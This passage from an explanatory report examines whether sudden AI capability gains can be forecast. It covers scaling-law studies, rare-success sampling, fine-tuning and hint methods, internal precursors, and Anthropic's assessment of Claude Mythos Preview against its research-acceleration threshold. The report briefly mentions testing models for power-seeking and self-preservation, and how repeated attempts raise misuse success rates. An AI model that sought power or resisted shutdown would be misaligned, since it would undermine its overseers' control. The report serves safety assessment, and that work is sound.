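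On eight of their twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores rose above chance only once the loss had fallen to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks by the probability the models assigned to the correct option. This measure has no built-in threshold, but the scores still stayed flat before rising.

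The Brier score gave a less clear result because it was already improving before the loss fell below 2.2, though it improved sharply after that. Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. If a model puts 100% on a random option out of four, its expected Brier score is 1.5. If it learns only to spread its probability evenly, the score falls to 0.75, which looks like a large improvement because lower is better. But its accuracy is still 25%, and so is the average probability it gives to the correct option. Some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA could come from models becoming less overconfident before they become any more able.

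Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually after a bend in the curve. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more abrupt rise. They used the Pythia models, small language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. For each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they had ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They gave the models simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and tracked the probability of the correct next token.

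That probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this jump varied between runs of the same size. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens to use. They copied attention patterns from a checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. With up to 16 attention components replaced, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. The sudden change was therefore in the model and not produced by the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous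 measures of a model's output.

The models were small and the tasks simple. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt at a time because the gain appeared at slightly different times for different prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. Their results show that a sudden gain can be real, and that chance can determine whether a small model has an ability by the end of training. An assessor comparing two such models of different sizes could therefore attribute a chance difference to size.

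Suddenness is also different from unpredictability. In *Emergence*, a survey that runs from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He lists discontinuity and unpredictability among other features that people associate with emergence, and says nobody has established whether novelty requires them. The bend that Du and colleagues found was gradual, but nobody could have predicted where it would come from the flat stretch before it. Conversely, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports using known precursors inside small models to predict when those models would make sudden gains.

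Unpredictability is a more serious problem for a fitted rule than suddenness. A sudden gain does little harm to an assessment if the assessor knows roughly when to expect it. Even a gradual gain looks sudden to anyone who tests only released models if it starts and finishes between two releases.

### What a smooth measure is worth to an assessor

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a dangerous ability, some underlying measure of it rises smoothly, but this helps an assessor only if that measure was recorded on earlier models. In the ten-token example, an assessor who had recorded per-token accuracies of 0.5 and 0.8 would know that fully correct answers were coming. An assessor with only pass-or-fail results from a short test would see no successes from the first model and perhaps a few from the second. Recovering the smooth measure afterwards would explain the jump, but too late for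 the release decision.

Even a recorded measure may not be enough to predict when scores will rise. Wei and colleagues found that the loss improved before the scores did, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Long tasks make such predictions very sensitive to small errors. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model with 98% reliability per step completes it 13% of the time, and a model with 99% reliability completes it 37% of the time. An error of one percentage point in estimating per-step reliability can therefore change the predicted success rate by a factor of almost three.

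Many dangerous tasks have no per-token measure. An addition problem has one right answer, so a tester can count how many tokens match it. But there are many ways to break into a computer, and a successful attack may share hardly any tokens with the tester's reference solution. Testers can get a smoother measure by splitting the attack into stages and recording how many the model completes. However, they have to guess in advance which stages matter, and a model that finds another route may skip them.

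The sharp metric may also be the right one for safety. An attack that completes nine of ten necessary stages doesn't give the attacker control of the computer. If the harm requires completing the whole task, it appears as abruptly as the values change in the last column of the table, even if the model improved smoothly at each token. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related point about the mirage argument, that what counts as mastering the task matters as well as the metric's mathematical form.

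This argument has limits, because attackers can make up for a model's failures. If a skilled person can do the one stage that the model can't, partial ability is already dangerous. An attacker can also try many times. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once about 9% of the time. With an 11% chance, success is almost certain. The model would therefore become dangerous between the first and second rows of the table, well before it looked competent on a single attempt. These figures overstate the benefit of trying again, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. A safety test should still specify how many attempts and how much human help it allows, since both change the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous.

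### How often scores follow a simple trend

The examples on both sides of the dispute are selected, and do not show how common predictable improvement is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at this more systematically. They went back to an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of several sizes on several bodies of text and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, they examined whether scores followed a simple curve when plotted against the models' loss on held-back text:

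y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts the text, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. If the curve fits, an analyst can estimate the constants on small models and use them to predict a larger model's score.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed this smooth and predictable improvement. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

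- inverse, where better models score worse;
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction;
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter too widely around the trend;
- trendless, where loss and score have no clear relation;
- breakthrough, where scores follow an S-shaped curve with a flat start.

Only the last of these resembles emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, so it would be wrong to conclude that 61% of abilities are emergent. The simple curve does not describe any of the 28 tasks well, and an analyst who extrapolated it would have no good reason to trust the result.

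Tasks that were predictable under one set of conditions were not always predictable under others. The results could depend on which text was used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a question-answering test called CoQA, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

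They also compared the results from Gadre's group with those of a second group that had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the scores from Gadre's group changed direction, while the second group's followed a clean trend. The two groups had used different model designs and question formats, and Gadre's group had given fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the data from Gadre's group showed a trend, because the second group's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

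The BoolQ result shows the risk of fitting a rule on only a few similar models. If four successive releases show no trend in a dangerous skill, they may cover too narrow a range to reveal one. The CommonsenseQA result matters because developers revise their tests. If a developer changes the question format between two models, a rule fitted on the old scores may no longer apply, even if the new model has no new ability.

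The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of fairly small research models, so it is not an estimate for the largest systems. Some tasks may have looked trendless because they were too hard for every model in the study. Lourie and colleagues add that better methods might make more tasks predictable. But the 39% counts tasks where the curve fits models already trained. Predicting a larger model's performance is harder, so the share of tasks where that works could be lower.

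### Steady averages over jumping tasks

Experts still disagreed in 2026 about how unpredictably new capabilities emerge. Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that it is not yet clear whether new forecasting methods will help. They give the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. Changing how people used the models revealed an ability that a test without the new prompt would have missed.

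An average score can rise smoothly even if the score on every task jumps suddenly. If models either fail or completely solve each of 100 tasks, and one task switches from failure to success each week, the average rises by one percentage point a week. An analyst could use this trend to forecast next month's average almost exactly, but not to predict which four tasks will switch by then.

Baherwani and colleagues trained a model to predict 16 output digits, each of which depended on its own combination of input digits. The model learned the combinations one after another, in an order that varied between training runs, and the loss for each digit dropped suddenly when the model learned its combination. With only 16 digits, these drops are still visible in the total loss. A language model's training loss averages over a huge number of tokens, so a single new skill would barely change it.

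A safety rule based on an average assumes that each ability improves at the same rate as the average. Suppose models have solved 40 of the 100 tasks, each release solves ten more, and one of the 60 unsolved tasks is dangerous. With no other information, the chance that the next release can do the dangerous task is 10 in 60, or about 17%. If there are five dangerous tasks and each is solved independently of the others, the chance that the next release can do at least one is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. The average doesn't show this risk because it rises steadily whichever tasks are solved. Dangerous tasks may be harder than average, which would lower these figures at first, and related tasks may be solved together. Either way, the assessor needs to test the dangerous tasks directly.

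Scores on a single test can depart far from the general trend, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026, leading models scored at most 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation treats scores obtained with this harness as the like-for-like comparison.

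Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend. According to Epoch AI's September figures, the leading score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points in half a year. Under the index's equation, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI would require a gain of about 28 index points, or two years of growth at that rate. For the rise to require only 7 points, the curve for ARC-AGI-3 would have to be about four times as steep. An analyst in March could not have estimated that slope, because nearly all ARC-AGI-3 scores were close to zero.

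The score rose over more than one release. Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30% in July, so anyone who tested each major release would have seen the ability improving. It is unclear from the scores whether the underlying skill grew suddenly, because a model can make partial progress and still score low. But an assessor who relied on the index alone would have recorded two ordinary quarters. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, but a safety rule could depend on a similar one, for instance by treating a model as easier to contain because it copes badly with unfamiliar environments. That assumption would have become much weaker in six months, while the index showed nothing unusual.

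### Successive releases differ in more than size

The studies that find smooth improvement mostly compare models built in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues make their claim about single families of models, and Du and colleagues kept the training text and the basic design fixed. But between releases, developers may change the training text, the training method, the model's size and the tools it can use.

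Such changes can produce an ability that no one would have expected from a model's size alone. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tests on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above chance. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this, but nobody had tested these separately because it would have been too expensive. More recently, Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computation, in which case a forecast based on training computation would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

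The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that had features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. No trend across models could have predicted the 37-percentage-point difference, because both scores belong to the same model. A developer can make such a change after release, when the safety assessment is already complete.

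## Methods for forecasting an ability before it appears

If every existing model scores zero on a test, an analyst has no trend to extend. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get around this by measuring success rates too small to show up on an ordinary test, making tasks easier until weak models could do them, predicting missing scores from other tests, and watching for the parts of a skill forming inside a network. Most of these forecasts did well on the models and tasks the researchers chose, but some covered less than a doubling in model size and others a thousandfold increase in computation.

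### Counting rare successes

A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts will almost always score zero on a test that allows one attempt. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers until r of them pass. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after a limit such as 100,000 attempts.

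To turn these rates into a forecast, they assume, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, that the loss per token falls as a power of the model's size, N. The success rate is then roughly

exp(−c·N^(−α))

so the logarithm of −log(rate) falls in a straight line as log N rises. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size halves −log(rate). A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would have successors that succeed 0.3%, 5.6% and 24% of the time. A test of 100 questions with one attempt each would probably show nothing for the first two of these four models, but PassUntil could measure both and fit the line.

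Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest one's score on a code-writing test to within 0.05%. The forecast used results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it extrapolated to a model less than twice as large. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. On some tasks, success also rose faster than the formula allows, so a line fitted to small models would underestimate the ability of large ones. The estimated success rate, r/K (successes divided by attempts), is also biased upward when r is small. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate.

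Repeated sampling can also show what one existing model would do if users tried many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers commonly estimated this chance for large k by fitting a straight line to success against attempts on logarithmic scales. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this method works badly on small samples. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the straight-line pattern may hold only when the number of attempts exceeds the analyst's budget.

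Kazdan and colleagues' replacement gives each problem its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that they fit to the counts of successes and failures. A forecast based on the average rate can be too high. If half the problems have a 2% success rate and the other half are impossible, the average is 1%, which would imply that 100 attempts at each problem solve 63% of them. The actual figure is 43%. The new method's forecasts were much closer to the true results than those of the older methods, but it assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt their prompts after each failure, and such attackers could succeed much sooner than forecast.

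### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst request is to produce harmful behaviour at the larger scale. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the model refused when asked once. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, using the same double logarithm as PassUntil but with the number of requests in place of model size.

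Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. −log(p) has then shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, which would be a straight line on the double-logarithmic scale, the worst request in 10,000 has a 4.6% chance and the worst in 100,000 has a 13% chance, far higher than any request in the test.

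Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on Claude models, using generated requests for help making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error across all their settings was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), though most of these probabilities were tiny and the absolute errors were below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

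A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The forecast assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and this is the assumption most relevant to a new model. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that people may start using a model in new settings because of what it can do. A new ability could therefore change the requests that the forecast depends on.

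### Making the task easier

Extra training on a task (fine-tuning) lets a weaker model start to succeed at it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to estimate when stronger models would succeed without the extra training. They describe accuracy as

A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is a model's loss on its original training text and B is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays flat until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, so the ability appears in weaker models. Snell and colleagues measured this for several amounts of fine-tuning data, D, fitted

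E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted their curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On four standard benchmarks, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 units of loss of the actual one. When they left the stronger checkpoints out of the fit, they could still predict emergence from models trained with about a quarter of the computation it required on two benchmarks, and about half on the other two. They note that OpenAI had made predictions for models trained with a thousand times more computation, but only on tasks where small models already succeeded.

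An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a hard set of programming problems after their loss fell by another 0.15. They estimated that this would require growing from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in size. They could not check the forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

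Using this method to forecast weapons abilities would require training a model on weapons data. The fine-tuned model would be dangerous, but testing it would also show what someone with access to the weights could already achieve with a few hundred examples. The method may work less well on long tasks. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when a model has to combine many skills, as an agent does.

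Hints can make a task easier without changing the model. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show a model part of a worked solution, either by revealing the first part of it or by hiding a random share of the words. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each word. Apart from extra terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, their formula is

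accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

where C is the logarithm of training computation and H is the strength of the hint. More help and more computation both move a model up the same curve. Suppose a small model scores 12% when it sees a whole solution, and a model trained with ten times the computation scores 50%. That gives β₁ = 2. If the small model's scores at weaker hints give β₂ = 6, a whole solution is worth as much as a thousandfold increase in computation. The small model would score only 0.03% without help, but the formula predicts 12% for an unaided model trained with a thousand times as much.

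The main test used Delphi, a series of models built to the same recipe at different sizes. Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ operations would score on grade-school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a curve fitted only to scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

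These results depended on some favourable conditions. The mean error of the best Delphi method rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when it used one training run at each size instead of an average over several. Beyond a tenfold increase in computation, forecasts from one kind of hint were too low and those from another too high, and their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model scored zero without hints, since the correct forecast there is trivially zero. Those cases would show how often the method predicts an ability that never appears, which an assessor would want to know.

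van Adrichem and colleagues also found a problem with treating rare successes as a measure of ordinary ability. They ranked seven weak models on a set of very hard questions, first by average accuracy and then by whether they got an answer right at least once in k attempts. At k = 5 the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62, but at k = 50 the correlation was 0.05. On competition mathematics, the rankings stayed the same. So the model most likely to succeed eventually may not be the one most likely to succeed first time, and an assessor has to decide which of these matters for the threat in question.

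### Predicting from other benchmarks

Another approach uses models' existing test scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected results for 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three weighted sums of the scores, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, the sums rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of computation, but Ruan and colleagues assumed that two models with the same three sums would do equally well on a new task, whatever their family. They could therefore fit one S-shaped curve per task to all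 the models.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models that had used the least computation and tested them on the other 30. The curves predicted several abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent, including unscrambling words, and did much better than curves based on computation alone. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models, though on one of the two agent benchmarks GPT-4 was the only model held back for the test. The researchers published the curves in May 2024. That September they checked them on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and reported that the predictions held up.

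In a later master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) refitted the method on a large public leaderboard, with less favourable results. The main ability it extracted mostly reflected model size, and the method overfitted the observed benchmarks because it did not account for measurement error. A statistical model that separated size, ability and error predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately. Accuracy on held-out tasks matters for safety because a test of a dangerous skill will usually differ from the benchmarks used to estimate the ability scores.

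The method also needs a few models that have begun to succeed. If every model in the fitting set scores zero on a hacking test, many curves fit equally well, and the analyst can't tell how much general ability a successful attack requires. Ruan and colleagues could often locate the steep part of a curve using models only slightly better than chance, so slight success may be enough. The uplift regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose has the same requirement, and measuring each outcome also takes a human trial.

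### A precursor inside the network

All the forecasts so far rely on model outputs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint from July 2026, instead uses a component that forms inside the network before the ability appears. Its only author, Gunner Levi Howe, ran the experiments on very small networks with one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before running the tests, but no third party held them.

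The ability Howe studied was copying, which means predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. To do this, a small network first needs an attention component that looks back one token, so that it can record which token came before which. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when the look-back component passed a set strength.

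The alarms came in almost the same order as the networks learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The median alarm came 975 steps before the network learned to copy, about 15% of the time it took to learn. A threshold on training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the networks just as well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe used half the networks to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and all 15 of the others learned to copy within it.

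Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on two new setups. It was right for all ten networks in the setup with wider networks and less repetition, and for nine of ten in the setup with a new language. It also raised no false alarms on networks that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Without these runs, a rule that always predicted success would look perfect.

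Howe next built a language in which looking back one token was useful in itself. The look-back component now formed in ten networks that could never learn to copy, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten. A stricter rule, which also required the first slight signs of copying, raised none. The correct version of the rule produced no false alarms in 33 runs, but a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would do the same about 18% of the time.

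The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold when the learning rate or batch size (the amount of text the network processes before each update) changed. Halving either one more than doubled the delay. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came after a fairly constant share of the training time before copying appeared, with a median of 84%. Under this revised rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means copying should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was correct for all five networks in a further test at a new learning rate.

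### Why the mechanism transferred better than the calibration

Other experiments in the preprint concern *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Howe compared several ways of forecasting when this would happen, using 466 training runs. One signal was the weight norm, the overall size of the network's parameters, which tracks progress in ordinary runs. A forecaster that combined it with other signals gave 10,400 steps of warning on an image-recognition task, with few false alarms.

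Howe then changed the training recipe to keep the norm at values where ordinary networks never learned the rule. These networks learned it anyway. The combined forecaster, which an assessor choosing on past data would have picked, failed worst of all, because it avoided false alarms by checking that the norm was at a value where ordinary networks did learn the rule. A simpler probe of what the network had represented still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms where failed runs resembled successful ones.

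The fix was to combine the simple probe with a range for the norm, taken from earlier experiments on what the network needs to generalise. This gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed recipe and missed no events. However, thresholds fitted on the image task did not work on arithmetic, or vice versa.

A fitted threshold relies on values that occurred together in past runs, but they may not occur together under a new training recipe. A mechanism describes what an ability is built from. In these small networks, copying requires a component that looks back one token, so that component has to form first at any learning rate. The mechanism doesn't determine how much later copying appears, which is why the fixed delay of 975 steps failed while the order held. The look-back component also appeared before copying in three families of public models that Howe had no part in training.

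An account of a mechanism can still be wrong or incomplete. Howe expected the look-back component to form even in text without repetition, but it didn't. In the language that made looking back useful in itself, the component appeared without the ability. The range for the norm came from Howe's earlier work on similar networks, so it was not entirely independent of the systems it was tested on. The evidence favours mechanisms over fitted thresholds, but it comes from one person's work on one copying ability and a few toy tasks. Nobody has a comparable account of what a large model needs before it can plan a cyberattack, and a developer that trains only one large model can't measure the delay across repeat runs.

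### Someone has to name the ability first

Every method above requires choosing an ability and a way to recognise it. The table shows what each method would need to forecast whether a future model could break into a well-defended computer network.

| Method | What the forecaster must have |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | An automatic check for a successful attack, and models that already succeed occasionally |
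| Extrapolating to deployment scale | Test requests that resemble those of real users |
| Fine-tuning | Example attacks to train on, often several hundred |
| Observational scaling laws | Some models that score above zero on a hacking test |
| Hints | A verified solution to every test task |
| Internal precursor | A known component that the ability depends on, and runs in which the ability cannot form |

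Developers' safety frameworks already list hacking and weapons work, so naming these abilities is easy. The other requirements are harder to meet. For their hardest questions, van Adrichem and colleagues got solutions from leading AI models and kept only the questions those models could solve. That works for predicting when a small model will catch up. For an ability that no model has, people would have to write the solutions, and a complete solution to a weapons task is itself dangerous. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could replay part of an agent's successful attempt, but they have not tried this or any other safety test.

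Harmless substitute tasks avoid the danger of testing the ability directly, but they are less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks outside the original sample. A substitute that barely passed would leave nearly three quarters of that variation unexplained, and extending the result to the dangerous task could add further error.

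A test can also be narrower than the behaviour it is named after, so a good forecast of its score could still miss that behaviour. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one specific answer for each substance and measured the probability of that answer or of a keyword in it. They point out that a model could give the same instructions for chlorine gas with the ingredients in the opposite order, which a test for the exact answer would miss. They checked some results with a looser keyword search. For power-seeking and self-preservation, they used questions with two possible answers, which may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

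A rise in general ability gives some warning of abilities that nobody has named. Ruan and colleagues extracted weighted sums of benchmark scores, the first of which measures general ability. If most skills rise with that sum, a large increase in it makes new skills more likely, including dangerous ones. But forecasters can't fit a curve for a skill they haven't named, so they can't estimate how much general ability it requires. If ten dangerous abilities will appear over the next few releases, assessors have named seven, and forecasts give timely warning of 90% of those, then they warn of 6.3 abilities on average. Perfect forecasts would raise this only to seven, while naming two more abilities at the same accuracy would raise it to 8.1.

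Assessors can also name an ability to forecast after they first see it. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest-risk requests during deployment, which would let a developer estimate how soon a rare behaviour will become common. If someone notices a new behaviour when it occurs once in 100,000 conversations and does little harm, assessors can forecast it from then on. The methods cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for and that is already reliable in the first model to have it.

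## What happened to fitted trends when Claude Mythos Preview arrived

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, Anthropic offered it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive use, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic described the model as a larger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases, so the card is a good record of how assessors respond when a model is well above their trend.

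The assessors had to decide, among other things, whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for automated AI research in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI, so faster progress from hiring more people or buying more computers doesn't count. The assessors could draw on tests with fixed cutoffs, a trend fitted to earlier models, and the experience of staff who had been using the model since 24 February.

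### Tests that recent models had outgrown

Anthropic had used a suite of automated research tasks as *rule-out* tests. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research, so a failure was reassuring. For some tasks, the designers had estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. The April card gives these results:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Equivalent human effort |
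|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small program that runs on an AI chip | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | above 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 = 4 hours |
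| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Opus 4.5 had already beaten the mark for training a language model by a factor of four. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer showed whether a model fell short of the threshold, and gave these results no weight in its decision.

A test provides weaker evidence of an ability when more models without that ability pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model able to double the pace of research would pass a test 99% of the time. If less capable models pass 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of that ability by about 5, which is the likelihood ratio. If they pass 95% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.04. An aggregation rule that kept the original weight would still treat each new pass as strong evidence of danger.

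The suite could still rank models. Three tasks have a 40-hour mark. Opus 4.6 reached none of these marks in its ordinary setup, and Mythos Preview reached two. An automated rule that counted them would have shown a large jump. It would also have been sensitive to the software around the model. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the chip task, well past the 40-hour mark and above Mythos Preview's score.

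Some of the scores were less reliable than they looked. In June, Anthropic found that its language-model training test had been running on several types of processor, which changed the measured speedups. On fixed hardware, Mythos Preview scored 60.8× and Opus 4.6 scored 30.8×, a ratio of about 2, compared with about 1.5 in the April figures. Opus 4.8 also scored lower than Opus 4.7 in the rerun. Transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, though its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. A rule that used average scores to measure ability would have underestimated Opus 4.8, because stopping early lowered its average.

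### A bend in the capabilities index

Anthropic also introduced a measure based on the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The AECI placed about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks were internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores with the public ones, so AECI values do not match those on Epoch AI's scale.

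To look for acceleration, Anthropic took the best configuration of each Claude model, dropped the models that had not set a new record, and plotted the rest against time. It then split the series at one model, called the breakpoint, fitted a line to each part and calculated

slope ratio = (points gained per year after the breakpoint) / (points gained per year before it)

The ratio compares the speed of progress after a breakpoint with the speed before it, so a ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. In its chart, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Opus 4.5, which gives the lowest ratio. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, which gives the highest.

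The higher ratio depends on a later slope set by a single step, from Opus 4.6, the previous record holder, to Mythos Preview, announced two months afterward. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later than it did, the slope would have been about half as steep and the ratio only a little above 2. An earlier breakpoint spreads the jump over more time and gives a lower ratio. Since the threshold is a doubling, a rule based on this ratio could have given either verdict, depending on which breakpoint the analyst chose.

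Anthropic uses the measure mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. If overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. In April the measure could no longer support that argument.

Anthropic checked the bend by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the ratio was relatively stable. But in its conclusion, it wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The direction of the change was therefore better supported than its size.

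Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis to address the concern that the newest model in a noisy series often looks like a break. It went back to each earlier release date, refitted the index using only the data available then, and checked whether that release had also looked like a break. This is the right test for a rule meant for new models, because it puts the analyst in the position of someone assessing the next release. Anthropic describes the procedure in the card but gives no figures from it.

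The index's greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracked, and acknowledged that this was itself a selection. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depended on the few that were hard enough. This made the index, which had been well calibrated for earlier models, least precise for the model that seemed to break the trend.

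### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct reason was that people had made the discoveries. Anthropic interviewed the staff behind the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic also said this reason was the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details are sensitive, though external reviewers received more detail.

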